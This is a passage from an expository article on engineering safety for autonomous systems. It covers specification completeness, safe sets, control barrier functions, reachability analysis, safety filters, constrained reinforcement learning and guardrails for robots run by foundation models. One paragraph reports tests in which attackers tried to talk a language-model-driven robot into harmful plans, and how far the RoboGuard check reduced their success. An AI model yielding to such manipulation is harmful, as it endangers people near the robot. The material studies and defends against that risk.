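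The difficulty is greatest when hazards are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very rare kinds of event together make up a substantial part of the danger. In an invented example, 10,000 kinds of odd situation, such as a mattress sliding off a lorry or a police officer waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road, each occur once in 10 million trips. Together they occur once in 1,000 trips, so a fleet that makes a million trips a week meets about 1,000 such situations a week. A million test trips would reveal only about 950 of the 10,000 kinds. Even if the designers wrote a perfect rule for each kind they had seen, the fleet would still meet about 905 situations a week that no rule covered.

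Small failure rates also add up across a long list. Suppose a car has 200 requirements and meets each of them on 99.99 per cent of trips, independently of the others. The share of trips on which it meets all 200 is

0.9999^200 ≈ 0.980.

About 2 per cent of trips therefore contain at least one violation. To reduce this to one trip in a million, the car could break each requirement only about once in 200 million trips. This assumes that the failures are independent. If heavy rain caused all the failures at once, only 0.01 per cent of trips would contain a violation, but each of those trips would contain 200 violations.

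How much the 2 per cent matters depends on what is on the list. If 190 of the requirements concern comfort and punctuality and only 10 are safety-critical, the car breaks a safety-critical requirement on about 0.1 per cent of trips, a twentieth of the overall rate. Under a standard of perfect compliance, however, a car that breaks a rule on one trip in 50 and a car that breaks one on one trip in a billion are equally unsafe. Sifakis and Harel contrast correctness with dependability, which they call "not a black or white concept" because it takes account of failure rates, rare events and misuse.

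### "Write a better specification"

Defenders of perfect compliance can answer most of these cases by proposing a better specification. Airbus could have required the brakes to work within 2 seconds of any touchdown. Khlaaf's safety requirement could cover speeding vehicles, and the soup robot's list could include the hob. "Never cross a solid line" could have an exception like the one in Idaho's law. Designers could even replace "never" with "on at most one trip in a billion". After almost any accident, someone can write a specification that would have ruled it out.

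The reply works less well as a defence of the definition. To find what is missing from a list of specifications, engineers have to ask what could cause harm, so they need an idea of safety that doesn't come from the list. If "every specification" means every specification needed to prevent harm, perfect compliance guarantees safety, but only because the list was chosen to make that true.

There is also a practical obstacle, which Zheng and colleagues call the specification bottleneck. Safety requirements are scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports, expert knowledge and unstated expectations, and rarely arrive as a complete formal list. A requirement such as "maintain a safe distance" has no precise meaning until somebody specifies the context, the uncertainty and the assumptions about the environment. The standard development process for safety-critical systems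 assumes that engineers know all the requirements at the start, which Sifakis and Harel consider unrealistic even for complex systems that aren't autonomous.

AI models can now help draft specifications. Zheng and colleagues describe TARGET, a tool that translates traffic regulations into a structured language and then into simulated driving tests, and SAFE, which reconstructs crashes from accident reports. They warn that a model can produce a formula that is grammatically valid but misstates the rule, omits an exception or adds an unsupported assumption, so they want other tools and people to check every draft. Their long-term goal is a "living" specification that engineers can trace to its sources and revise as testing and use reveal new conditions.

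A living specification is probably the best version of the defender's reply. But if safety means perfect compliance, and engineers add a rule on Tuesday after a near miss on Monday, a car that was safe on Monday may be unsafe on Tuesday, although the car has not changed. It would be more natural to say that the car was unsafe all along and the engineers have only now found out, but that judgement relies on a standard of safety other than the list.

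Sifakis and Harel, who build on earlier work with Assaf Marron, expect less from lists of specifications written at design time. They describe a trend away from establishing correctness at design time and towards run-time assurance, in which safeguards operate while the machine is working. As in the driverless-car example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a monitor can hand control to a simpler backup system. It checks the output of an untrusted system, such as a neural network, for violations of a few essential properties, and returns control once that system has recovered. Zheng and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which the backup system might brake in an emergency or make a drone hover safely. Engineers then don't have to prove that the neural network is correct or foresee everything that could make it fail.

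Designers still have to write specifications for the monitor. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* notes that run-time safeguards can fail if the specification is incomplete, information about the machine's state is out of date, the model of its motion is inaccurate or no safe action remains. The braking logic at Warsaw was a run-time safeguard. It checked wheel load and wheel speed to prevent the spoilers and reversers from deploying in the air, but it blocked them when the aircraft needed them.

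The monitor also has to act early enough for the backup system to prevent the harm, as Sifakis and Harel stress. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour and braking at 6 m/s² needs 16 metres to stop. If the monitor acts when a pedestrian is 10 metres ahead, braking can no longer prevent the collision, even though the car hasn't yet broken any rule against touching people.

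## Safety as staying inside a safe set

Control theorists call a state safe only if the system can avoid failure from that state for all future time. By this definition, a car that has hit nothing but can no longer stop in time is already in an unsafe state.

### How a state can be lost before anything goes wrong

The definition is easiest to follow for a car that drives straight towards a fixed obstacle and whose only control is its brakes. The *state* of a system is the information needed now to predict what it will do next. This car's state is its distance d to the obstacle and its speed v. The *dynamics* are the rules for how the state changes. The distance shrinks at v metres per second, and the speed falls at the braking rate b, which can be at most a = 6 m/s².

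*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) uses the term *failure set* for the states in which the system has already failed. Here, those are the states where d is below zero, meaning the bumper is inside the obstacle. All other states make up the *constraint set*.

A car can be in the constraint set and still be certain to crash. At 12 m/s (43 km/h) it needs v²/(2a) = 144/12 = 12 metres to stop. If the obstacle is 10 metres away, the car will hit it at 4.9 m/s even if it brakes fully from that instant. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the more drastic example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. What matters is the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop:

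h = d − v²/(2a)

A car moving at 12 m/s is safe at 15 metres, where h is 3, but can't avoid a crash at 10 metres, where h is −2.

To guarantee safety indefinitely, engineers look for a set of states that the system never has to leave. A set is *forward invariant* under a given controller if every run that starts in the set stays in it. It is *control invariant* if at least one controller would keep the system inside. A control invariant set that contains no failure states is a *safe set*.

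The states with h ≥ 0 form a safe set. On its edge, where h = 0, a fully braking car uses up distance exactly as fast as its stopping distance shrinks, so h stays at zero until the car stops. Lamport's proof about the shared buffer had the same structure. No single step could break the property, so no run could. For continuous motion, the corresponding result is Nagumo's theorem of 1942. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Data-Driven Safety Filters* that a set with a smooth edge is forward invariant exactly when the motion at every point on the edge runs along it or back inside.

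The set h ≥ 0 is also the largest safe set this car can have, because the car cannot stop in time from any state outside it. Control theorists call the largest safe set the *viability kernel*. Smaller safe sets are easy to find, such as the set of all states in which the car is parked short of the obstacle. Hsu and colleagues joke that customers may return a robot that stays safe by never moving, and they recall prototype driverless cars that took the off-ramp after failing to merge onto a moderately busy highway.

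Whether a state is safe also depends on the controller and the available actions. If the controller never brakes harder than 3 m/s², for the passenger's comfort, the car needs 24 metres to stop from 12 m/s, and the state at 15 metres is no longer safe. A car that can swerve has more safe states than one that can only brake. With a lateral acceleration of 6 m/s², it would move 1.5 metres sideways in about 0.7 seconds while travelling 8.5 metres forward. If that is enough to clear the obstacle and the next lane is empty, even the state at 10 metres is safe.

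Under perfect compliance, a designer would write the same requirement as the specification □(d ≥ 0). The run that starts 10 metres away violates it only on impact, about 1.2 seconds later. The designer of a run-time monitor needs to know the earlier moment when the violation becomes unavoidable, and the safe set identifies that moment.

### How fast the margin may shrink

A *safety filter* sits between the planner and the brakes. It passes on the planner's command unless that would take the car out of the safe set, in which case it changes the command. The crudest filter does nothing until h reaches zero and then brakes fully. That is enough in theory, but it jolts the passenger and leaves no room for error.

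A gentler method limits how fast h may fall. The margin h changes for two reasons: the car uses up distance at the rate v, and braking shortens the stopping distance at the rate vb/a. Together:

rate of change of h = −v + vb/a

The *barrier condition* requires this rate to be at least −γh, where γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin may then shrink quickly while it is large but only slowly when it is small. Solving for b gives the least braking that satisfies the condition:

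b ≥ a(1 − γh/v)

With γ = 1 per second, a car travelling at 12 m/s with the obstacle 15 metres away must brake at 6 × (1 − 3/12) = 4.5 m/s² or more. At 40 metres, h is 28 and the formula gives −8 m/s². The negative value means that the condition requires no braking and even allows the car to speed up. The table shows the minimum braking required at 12 m/s, in m/s², for three values of γ.

| Distance | h | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
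|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 28 | none | none | none |
| 24 m | 12 | 3.0 | none | none |
| 15 m | 3 | 5.25 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 12 m | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 10 m | −2 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 8.0 |

The smaller γ is, the earlier the car must brake. As long as h is zero or more, the condition never requires more than the 6 m/s² that the brakes can deliver. At 10 metres it always requires more than that, because the car has already left the safe set. If h starts at 3 metres and the condition holds throughout with γ = 1, h is at least 3e^(−t) metres after t seconds. This lower bound is 1.1 metres after one second and never reaches zero.

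A function that makes this work, such as h, is called a *control barrier function*. The filter built on it outputs the permitted command closest to the planner's. At 15 metres, for example, it raises a command of 2 m/s² to 4.5 but leaves a command of 5 unchanged. The filter finds its output by minimising the squared difference between the two commands, subject to the barrier condition and the limits of the brakes. This is a quadratic program, a kind of problem that computers solve very quickly.

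Some measures of distance from failure don't work as barriers. If the designer used d in place of h, the condition would be v ≤ γd, which doesn't include braking. Once the car violated this condition, no braking command could restore it immediately, because brakes change the speed first and the distance only later. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out the same difficulty for robot arms, where a limit on position may need a more complex barrier if the controller sets torques rather than speeds.

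### What each kind of filter guarantees, and at what cost

A barrier filter guarantees that the system never leaves the set h ≥ 0, provided that it starts there, the model is right and a permitted command always exists. The filter needs little computing power while the system runs. Wabersich and colleagues describe a racing drone that flies at 100 kilometres per hour with such a filter running on its onboard computer. Finding h is the hard part. For the braking car it follows from school physics, but Wabersich and colleagues say that a well-established method for complicated machines with limited motors is still an open research question. Designers often settle for a set smaller than the viability kernel, which restricts the system more than safety requires.

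*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the viability kernel itself. It treats safety as a game in which one player controls the car and an opponent controls every disturbance, such as gusts of wind or slippery patches. The value V of a state is the smallest margin the car will ever have if both sides play as well as they can. With g for the present margin, which is d in the braking example, V satisfies:

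V(state) = min { g(state), max over commands of min over disturbances of V(next state) }

The computer starts with V = g and works backwards in time until V stops changing. The states with V ≥ 0 are the viability kernel. For the braking car without disturbances, V equals h.

This method gives the strongest guarantee of the three, since it covers every disturbance within the assumed bounds and excludes no safe state except through rounding errors. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the braking car needs 10,000 points, but a system with six variables needs a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. A car driving among three others needs sixteen, four for each car: two coordinates, a speed and a heading.

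Neural networks can approximate V for larger systems. In *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) trained one for a rocket with six variables in about two hours on a single graphics card. They had to estimate how far off the network's values might be, so their result is a statistical claim and lacks the certainty of the exact method.

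Before a *predictive filter* passes on a command, it simulates a backup plan to check that the system could still reach a known safe condition afterwards. This way, the safe set doesn't have to be described in advance. For example, if the filter checks the braking car every tenth of a second and the planner keeps commanding a steady 12 m/s, the car moves 1.2 metres closer with each step. At 15 metres, the filter lets the command through because the car could still stop from 13.8 metres. At 13.8 metres, it does so again because the car could still stop from 12.6. At 12.6 metres, another step would leave only 11.4, which is too little to stop in. The filter therefore carries out the braking plan it checked one step earlier, and the car stops with 0.6 metres to spare. The guarantee depends on always having a valid backup plan, even if the car never uses it.

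The known safe condition can involve motion. Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in a safe area for aeroplanes and a safe orbit for spacecraft. They also describe a filter that saved the life of a student pilot who lost consciousness while turning an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed no information about why the aircraft was diving. A filter works the same way whether the commands come from a person, a simple program or a neural network.

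Wabersich and colleagues tried all three methods on the same simulated pendulum, which a weak motor had to keep nearly upright while a series of commands pushed it toward falling. Every filter kept it within its limits. The reachability calculation, done beforehand, took about a minute on an ordinary laptop for only two variables. The barrier filter gave smooth commands but a noticeably smaller safe set. The predictive filter gave smooth commands and a large safe set, but it needed several orders of magnitude more computation while the pendulum was moving. Looking fewer steps ahead reduced that computation but also shrank the safe set.

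### What the guarantee takes for granted

Each of these guarantees applies only to the model, as does a proof of perfect compliance. Suppose the engineers assumed a = 6 m/s², but the road is wet and the tyres can provide only 4 m/s². From 12 m/s, the car now needs 18 metres to stop. At 15 metres from the obstacle, the filter still calculates a margin of 3 metres, but the car will hit the obstacle at 4.9 m/s even if it brakes fully from that point.

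The engineers could design for the worst case instead. With a = 4, the filter would treat 15 metres at 12 m/s as unsafe even on a dry road. If they also allowed for ice, with a = 1, the stopping distance would be 72 metres and the car would be useless in a city. Or they could exclude ice from the *operational design domain*, the conditions, such as road, weather and speed, in which a system is designed to work. Hsu and colleagues use this idea to answer the complaint that control theorists demand absolute safety. They reply that a guarantee states the conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a particular class of failure. The reply is fair, but someone must still ensure that the car does not drive on ice.

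Bounds on disturbances raise the same difficulty. A *robust* guarantee covers every disturbance within the bounds, while a *probabilistic* one requires only that the chance of ever failing stay below a small threshold. Hsu and colleagues think a probabilistic guarantee suits a robot vacuum cleaner, for which an occasional bump is acceptable. They are warier of it for driverless cars, because fatal events are often so rare that they hardly affect the statistics.

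The filter also needs an accurate measurement of the present state. Gao and colleagues list up-to-date measurements and correct timing among the conditions for a barrier filter to work. At 12 m/s, a distance reading that is a quarter of a second old is wrong by 3 metres, so if it shows 15 metres, the true distance is 12 and the whole margin is gone. Such errors can also leave a predictive filter without any plan that meets its limits. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) reports that unmodelled dynamics and sensor noise often have this effect in practice.

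Another requirement is *control authority*, which means enough braking, steering or thrust to stay in the safe set. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) reports simulated trials of a ground robot in which one barrier-based method broke its safety limits 8 times because its quadratic program had no solution. A person who steps out from behind a delivery van can also suddenly put a car outside its safe set. One remedy that Hsu and colleagues describe is to treat all unseen space as occupied, so that the robot can always stop within the space it knows to be free. A car that can see 20 metres ahead and brake at 6 m/s² could then drive at no more than 15.5 m/s, or 56 km/h. This protects it from stationary obstacles, but protection from moving people and vehicles requires further assumptions about what they will do.

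Finally, somebody has to define the failure set. For a race car, Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, include leaving the track and touching another vehicle in that set. They regard such choices as part of a "social contract" between the operator, the public and policymakers. For the car behind the delivery van, somebody must decide whether a wheel over the solid line counts as failure or only a collision does. The mathematics works equally well either way, so it can't show which failure set is right.

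### Robots that run on foundation models

A failure set is hardest to write for a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language and works in people's homes. Many such robots now run on foundation models, large neural networks that developers first train on broad data and then adapt to particular jobs. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, divide the safety of these robots into three parts:

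- *Action safety* means that the robot's movements stay within physical limits, such as those on collisions, joint angles and force.
- *Decision safety* means that what the robot does is appropriate to the situation. A robot that puts a soft toy on a hot stove may move perfectly and still start a fire.
- *Human-centred safety* means that people find the robot predictable, understandable and trustworthy over time, so that the physical, mental and social risks stay acceptable.

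The filters described so far provide action safety. Kim and colleagues argue that such filters can't recognise a hazard that depends on meaning, such as a dangerous way of handing someone a knife. An engineer could in principle describe a toy on a stove as a region of physical state by including the stove's temperature and the toy's material. But nobody can list all such combinations for a whole household, and a robot's sensors don't measure most of the quantities involved.

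Human-centred safety fits the definition less well because it depends on what people expect, and a robot that merely seems unsafe may not be unsafe. Surprise can be dangerous, though, when a person shares the controls. Oh and colleagues studied shared control with 83 people in a realistic racing simulator. Some drove with a filter that took over only at the last moment, and others with a barrier-type filter that adjusted their steering and braking gradually. The gradual filter kept the cars at least as safe, and drivers felt more comfortable and more in control. Both filters relied on a value function that a neural network had learned, so the evidence for their safety comes from the trials, not from a proof.

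For decision safety, some developers check the robot's plan before it moves. Gao and colleagues describe RoboGuard, in which a language model that never sees the user's instructions turns general rules into exact conditions for the current scene. If a person is standing in a certain area, "do not harm anyone" becomes a ban on entering that area. In tests where attackers tried to talk a robot into harmful plans, RoboGuard cut their success rate from 92.3 to 2.3 per cent. When the attackers adapted to the defence, they succeeded in 2.5 to 5.2 per cent of attempts. These are good results, but the check can fail if its rules or its description of the scene are wrong, and low attack success rates in tests do not provide the guarantee a control theorist would want.

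Kim and colleagues propose combining the two kinds of check. A *decision gate* examines each plan and can reject it or ask the user what they meant. An *action gate*, a safety filter, then checks every movement command before it can reach the motors. Their example is a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate working alone might forbid hot objects near children and stop the robot halfway, with the pan still in its hand. In the combined design, the monitoring software turns the danger into a region that the action gate can enforce. The robot must stay 1 metre from the child, although 0.3 metres would be enough to avoid a collision, and it slows down and puts the pan somewhere further away.

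Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s towards the child and can brake at 1 m/s². By the braking formula, it needs half a metre to stop. When it is 1.5 metres from the child, it can travel another 0.7 metres before braking under the collision limit, but it has to brake at once under the larger limit for hot objects.

This is a proposal with worked examples, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge its weaknesses. A large model may take too long to evaluate a plan, so the action gate may have to slow the robot down while it waits. The models that make and check the plan may also have been trained on much the same data, so both may miss the same hazard. If neither identifies the pan as hot, the action gate will keep the robot 0.3 metres from the child and register no violation.

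## How much behaviour is constraint and how much is performance

A safety filter restricts a machine's planner only near the edge of the safe set. Well inside the set, the planner is free to optimise for speed, comfort or economy. This suggests that most of what a complex system does is performance, meaning the pursuit of objectives, and that only a small part is constraint. If so, perfect compliance with specifications is mainly a standard for how well the system does its job.

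The claim is plausible for a driverless car, which adjusts its speed and steering many times a second and is rarely about to hit anything. Testing the claim requires deciding what to count, such as the requirements on a list, the time during which a filter intervenes, or the commands the filter forbids.

### Counting requirements

Sogokon and colleagues discuss thirteen hypothetical requirements, taken from work by Gross, for the system that turns a spacecraft by spinning wheels inside it. Two limit the wheel speed and acceleration that the computer may command, to prevent damage to the spacecraft. Three require the spacecraft to be able to point in any direction about each of its axes. The other eight each have a *threshold* and a more ambitious *objective*. For example, the threshold for pointing error is below 1 degree, and the objective is below 0.08 degrees.

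Sogokon and colleagues treat the thresholds as safety-critical and the objectives as highly desirable but not safety-critical. On that basis, only 2 of the 13 requirements (15 per cent) are purely about safety, but 10 (77 per cent) contain a safety-critical threshold. Counting each threshold and objective separately gives 21 items, of which 10 (48 per cent) are safety-critical.

The classification is also open to dispute. One threshold requires the spacecraft to settle within 5 minutes after a turn. A spacecraft that takes 6 minutes may be useless for photography without endangering anything. If only the two limits that prevent damage count as constraints, the share falls to 2 in 21, or just under 10 per cent.

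Requirements in ordinary language are even harder to count. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) cites rule 163 of Britain's Highway Code, which tells overtaking drivers to move back to the left as soon as they can but not to cut in. The rule combines an objective, moving back promptly, with a constraint, not cutting in. Counting requirements also gives a rule against hitting pedestrians the same weight as a rule about cabin temperature.

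### Counting interventions

Some studies report how often a safety filter changed the planner's command. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested a controller that adapts to a passenger's preferences and susceptibility to motion sickness. A safety supervisor overrode it on 1.6 per cent of control steps during learning. For the trained controllers, the average override rate ranged from 0.6 to 4.3 per cent across nine passenger profiles. The car had no collisions in 2,304 learning episodes or 1,188 evaluation episodes.

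Those figures fit the claim, but other filters intervene far more. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared three filters on the same simulated tasks. Each relies on a backup plan, such as moving to a safer lane. The table shows the percentage of time each filter changed the planner's command, averaged over five trials.

| Filter | Robot in a hallway | Reached the goal? | Car on a highway |
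|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 71.2 | No | 39.2 |
| Model Predictive Shielding | 44.7 | No | 32.5 |
| gatekeeper | 12.5 | Yes | 0 |

In the highway task, the car's own lane was clear, another vehicle occupied the next lane, and the backup plan was to move to the empty lane beyond that. Backup CBF and Model Predictive Shielding check whether the car could start its backup plan immediately or almost immediately, so they made it change lanes when it could safely have driven straight on. The gatekeeper filter also checks later switches to the backup plan, and lets the planner continue if any of them would work. All three were tested on the same task with the same planner, so the gap between 0 and 39 per cent comes from the filters.

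A low intervention rate can mislead too. If a planner has learned to keep a generous distance from the car in front, the filter may never intervene, even though the need to avoid a collision constantly affects the planner's choice of speed.

How often a safety filter intervenes also depends on the surroundings. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) reports simulations of a junction without traffic lights, with 100 test cases each for three, four and five vehicles. Without the filter, the vehicles collided in 4, 12 and 15 cases respectively. With it they never collided, but it intervened in 8, 21 and 38 cases. With five vehicles, 23 of the 38 cases would have ended without a collision anyway.

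### Counting forbidden commands

*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance with a Control-Constrained Formulation* (Wang, Dhande and Bansal, 2024) defines the *set of safe controls* as the commands that keep a system inside its safe set at a given instant. This set includes every command the system can carry out, except on the edge of the safe set, where it includes only some of them.

The share of commands that a safety constraint rules out depends on the moment, the filter and the range of commands available. For the braking car at 12 m/s, the constraint rules out nothing until the obstacle is 12 metres away, and then everything except full braking. With a barrier filter, the share changes gradually. At 15 metres with γ = 1, the car must brake at 4.5 m/s² or more, which rules out 75 per cent of the braking range. With γ = 2, the filter rules out 50 per cent. If the car can also accelerate at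 up to 3 m/s², the share for γ = 1 rises to 83 per cent.

Park and colleagues propose a more general measure, called *ε-restrictiveness*. Theirs is a predictive filter that looks for a backup plan by drawing N random plans for what the system could do after the planner's command. It intervenes only if none of them is safe. The filter is ε-restrictive if, whenever it intervenes, another random plan would have had a probability of at most ε of being safe. To establish this with confidence 1 − β, the filter needs

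N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

plans. For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, that is 757 plans at every step.

Two filters can meet the same ε and still differ in how often they intervene. Park and colleagues placed a simulated robot at every free point of a fine grid among obstacles and counted the points at which the filter intervened. With ε = 0.1, it intervened at 4,672 points using their method of drawing plans and at 5,730, or 23 per cent more, using an older one. The older method tended to draw similar plans, so it often missed safe ways round the obstacles. Park and colleagues acknowledge that ε depends on how the filter draws its plans and can't be an absolute measure of restrictiveness.

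No general figure exists for how much of a system's behaviour is constraint. The studies support the claim that a good filter can leave a planner's actions unchanged nearly all the time in easy conditions, but they don't show that interventions stay rare in heavy traffic or a narrow hallway.

### Constraint, penalty or average

Designers who separate constraints from objectives still have to express the separation mathematically. Hawasly and colleagues worked at Five, a British driverless-car company. Their planner has hard constraints on physical feasibility, road boundaries and collisions, and soft constraints that favour steady progress and smooth driving. Let J be the cost of a run, such as its travel time, and let C be the number of violations in it. Three formulations are common:

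- *Constraint:* minimise J, subject to C = 0.
- *Penalty:* minimise J + λC, where λ is the price of a violation.
- *Bounded average:* minimise the average of J, subject to the average of C being at most d.

The bounded average is the idea behind the *constrained Markov decision process*. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most common way to state safety in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards by trial and error. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible while keeping the expected total of a separate cost below a limit.

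Suppose a car can approach a junction in two ways. The slow approach takes 30 seconds and never breaks the clearance rule. The fast approach takes 20 seconds but breaks the rule in 2 per cent of runs. Under the constraint, the car always takes the slow approach.

Under the penalty, the fast approach counts as 20 + 0.02λ seconds, so the car takes it whenever λ is below 500. With λ at 400, the car always goes fast and violates the rule in 2 per cent of runs. At 600, it always goes slowly. As Kushwaha and colleagues point out, a weighted sum doesn't guarantee that the constraint holds unless somebody has tuned the weights.

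If average violations are limited to d = 0.01 per run, the best policy is to go fast with probability 0.5. The car then takes 25 seconds on average and commits 0.01 violations per run. Many learning algorithms search for the right λ by raising it when violations exceed the limit and lowering it when they fall below. Here, λ would hover around 500 seconds per violation, where the two approaches have the same total of travel time and violation penalty.

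A bound of 0.01 on expected violations per run permits one violation in every hundred runs, so a fleet that makes a million trips a week could violate the rule 10,000 times and still comply. The same bound also permits 100 violations in a single run out of 10,000. A designer who considers that worse can limit the average number of violations over the worst runs, a measure called conditional value at risk. Over the worst one in a thousand runs, that average is 1 if one run in a hundred has a single violation, and 10 if one run in 10,000 has 100.

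Discounting can weaken the bound much further. Reinforcement learning often gives later rewards and costs less weight, for instance by multiplying them by 0.99 for each step of delay. A collision at step 500 then counts as 0.99^500, or about 0.0066. At ten steps a second, a policy that crashes 50 seconds into every run would therefore meet the limit of 0.01.

### Three levels of satisfaction

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks these formulations by the kind of assurance they give. In the table, c is a measured quantity that must not exceed zero, such as the required clearance minus the actual clearance.

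| Level | What holds | Form |
|---|---|---|
| III: guaranteed | The constraint holds at every step | c ≤ 0 |
| II: probabilistic | The constraint holds at each step with probability at least p | Pr(c ≤ 0) ≥ p |
| I: encouraged | Violations carry a penalty, or their expected total has a limit | c ≤ s, with a penalty on s; or E[sum of c] ≤ d |

Both the penalty and the bounded average belong to the lowest level. Despite its name, a constrained Markov decision process only encourages the system, in Brunke and colleagues' terms, to satisfy the constraint at any given step. If c can be negative, a large clearance at one step can offset a breach at another.

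A requirement's level alone doesn't determine how strict it is. At level II with p = 0.99, the car may violate the constraint at 1 per cent of steps. If those violations are independent, a run of 100 steps has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one. A level I limit of 0.01 expected violations per run allows violations in at most 1 per cent of runs, so here the lower level is much stricter. Brunke and colleagues note that engineers often mix the levels, for example by guaranteeing motor limits while only encouraging position limits.

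Writing a hard constraint into a planner doesn't guarantee that the constraint will be met, because the planner has to solve its optimisation problem in the time available. Hawasly and colleagues speed up the solver by using a neural network to suggest a starting point, but they say the specifications may still go unmet if the solver doesn't finish in time.

### Designing for both, or filtering afterwards

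A planner that doesn't account for a constraint may steer straight towards an obstacle, and the filter then has to force a late detour. If the planner accounts for the constraint from the start, it can choose a better route. Two studies compared these approaches.

Wang, Dhande and Bansal simulated a boat that had to get close to a goal within two seconds while a current carried it past two obstacles. They computed the safe set by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, then searched for the best-performing route using only safe commands. They tested this joint method and four alternatives from 100 random starting points.

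| Method | Safe runs (%) | Average extra cost compared with the joint method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint method | 100 | – |
| Sampling planner with a penalty for obstacles | 19 | 14.96 |
| The same planner with a safety filter | 100 | 23.17 |
| Planner with constraints, looking a short way ahead | 11 | 2.13 |
| Older joint method | 96 | 4.48 |

Without the filter, the penalty-based planner was unsafe in four runs out of five. The filter made it safe, but its routes cost 23 per cent more than those of the joint method. Filtering accounts for only part of that difference, because the planner tended to settle on poor routes, which were already about 15 per cent more expensive without the filter. The joint method needed 21 minutes of computation beforehand, compared with 3 seconds for the filter.

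*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to a robot arm with 14 variables. The arm had to move a heavy load past a cylinder while its motors were weaker than normal. At each step, the planner computed a short plan that had to end inside the safe set. A neural network estimated that set because an exact calculation was impossible. The table gives the percentage of 100 simulated trials without a collision.

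| Steps planned ahead | Joint method | Planner with filter | Planner alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80 | 80 | 53 |
| 8 | 81 | 83 | 70 |
| 10 | 84 | 88 | 81 |
| 12 | 84 | 90 | 83 |
| 15 | 88 | 82 | 84 |

In these simulations, the filter was at least as safe as the joint method at every setting except the longest. The joint method kept the arm further from the cylinder on average than the filter did. It also kept the arm slightly closer to the goal at four of the five settings, although those differences were smaller than the variation between trials. On a real arm, the joint method avoided a virtual obstacle in 8 of 10 trials, the filter in 4 and the planner alone in 3. That result favours joint design, but ten trials are too few to be conclusive.

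In theory, the joint method can't fail if the safe set is exact and the arm starts inside it. In the simulations, it failed 83 times. In 72 of these cases, the solver had failed to find a plan that met the constraint of ending in the safe set, even though the arm was still inside that set.

Filtering can also make a system less tolerant of error, which travel time doesn't measure. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) studied a filter that keeps an aircraft's pitch rate, the speed at which its nose rises or falls, within limits. The filter succeeded, but while it was active the control system lost all its gain and phase margins. These margins measure how much error in the strength or timing of its responses a control system can tolerate before it becomes unstable. The engineers had designed the original controller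 to have these margins, and the filter removed them when the aircraft was near its limits.

### Where the division breaks down

A camera system's detection performance affects safety, because a missed pedestrian can be fatal. The term for such shortfalls in the road-vehicle standards is "performance insufficiency". Engineers score these systems by the percentage of objects they find, but this counts every miss equally, even though missing a child at 15 metres may cause a death and missing a parked car 100 metres away may have no effect. Hawasly and colleagues therefore simulate the whole car with realistic detection errors to find out which ones lead to dangerous driving.

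A system can detect a danger and still fail to avoid it if its designers have accidentally turned a constraint into an objective, which a better-scoring plan can override. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulated car approaching animals crossing the road. One monitor detected the conflict and proposed braking, but the car's software chose between proposals by score, and the normal driving plan scored higher. The car braked too late and hit the animals. In another test, a monitor of the software's uncertainty had to give a warning for three updates in a row before it could intervene. The warning didn't last that long, and the car hit a pedestrian.

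Needless braking can be a safety problem as well as a discomfort, even though stopping for a nonexistent obstacle breaks no rule about collisions. Suppose a car travelling at 12 m/s brakes at 6 m/s² for a phantom obstacle while another car follows 10 metres behind at the same speed. If the second driver takes 1 second to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car hits the first at 4.9 m/s. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates a monitor by both its "safety gain" and its "availability cost", which is the performance lost because of the monitor, and in this example that cost includes a crash.

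Better information can reduce both drawbacks. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a simple safety layer in a simulated car sometimes braked hard for false obstacles outside the car's lane. When it could use lane information from the machine-learning software, under restrictions, it made far fewer emergency stops and more often just eased off the throttle.

For a delivery drone, reaching a landing place is itself a safety requirement, because a drone with an empty battery may fall on somebody. Sogokon and colleagues describe a standard form for such cases, called *reach-avoid*:

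◇[0,T] Target ∧ □[0,T] Safe

Suppose a drone must reach its landing pad within T seconds and remain in safe states throughout. It has 20 minutes of charge and is 6 kilometres from the pad. At 10 m/s the flight takes 10 minutes, which leaves 10 to spare, but a headwind that halves its ground speed uses up the whole margin. Designers can restore the division between constraint and performance by including the battery's charge in the state and adding "airborne with no charge" to the failure set. Sorting requirements by topic doesn't work, because "reach the destination" is an objective for a robotaxi and a constraint for this drone.

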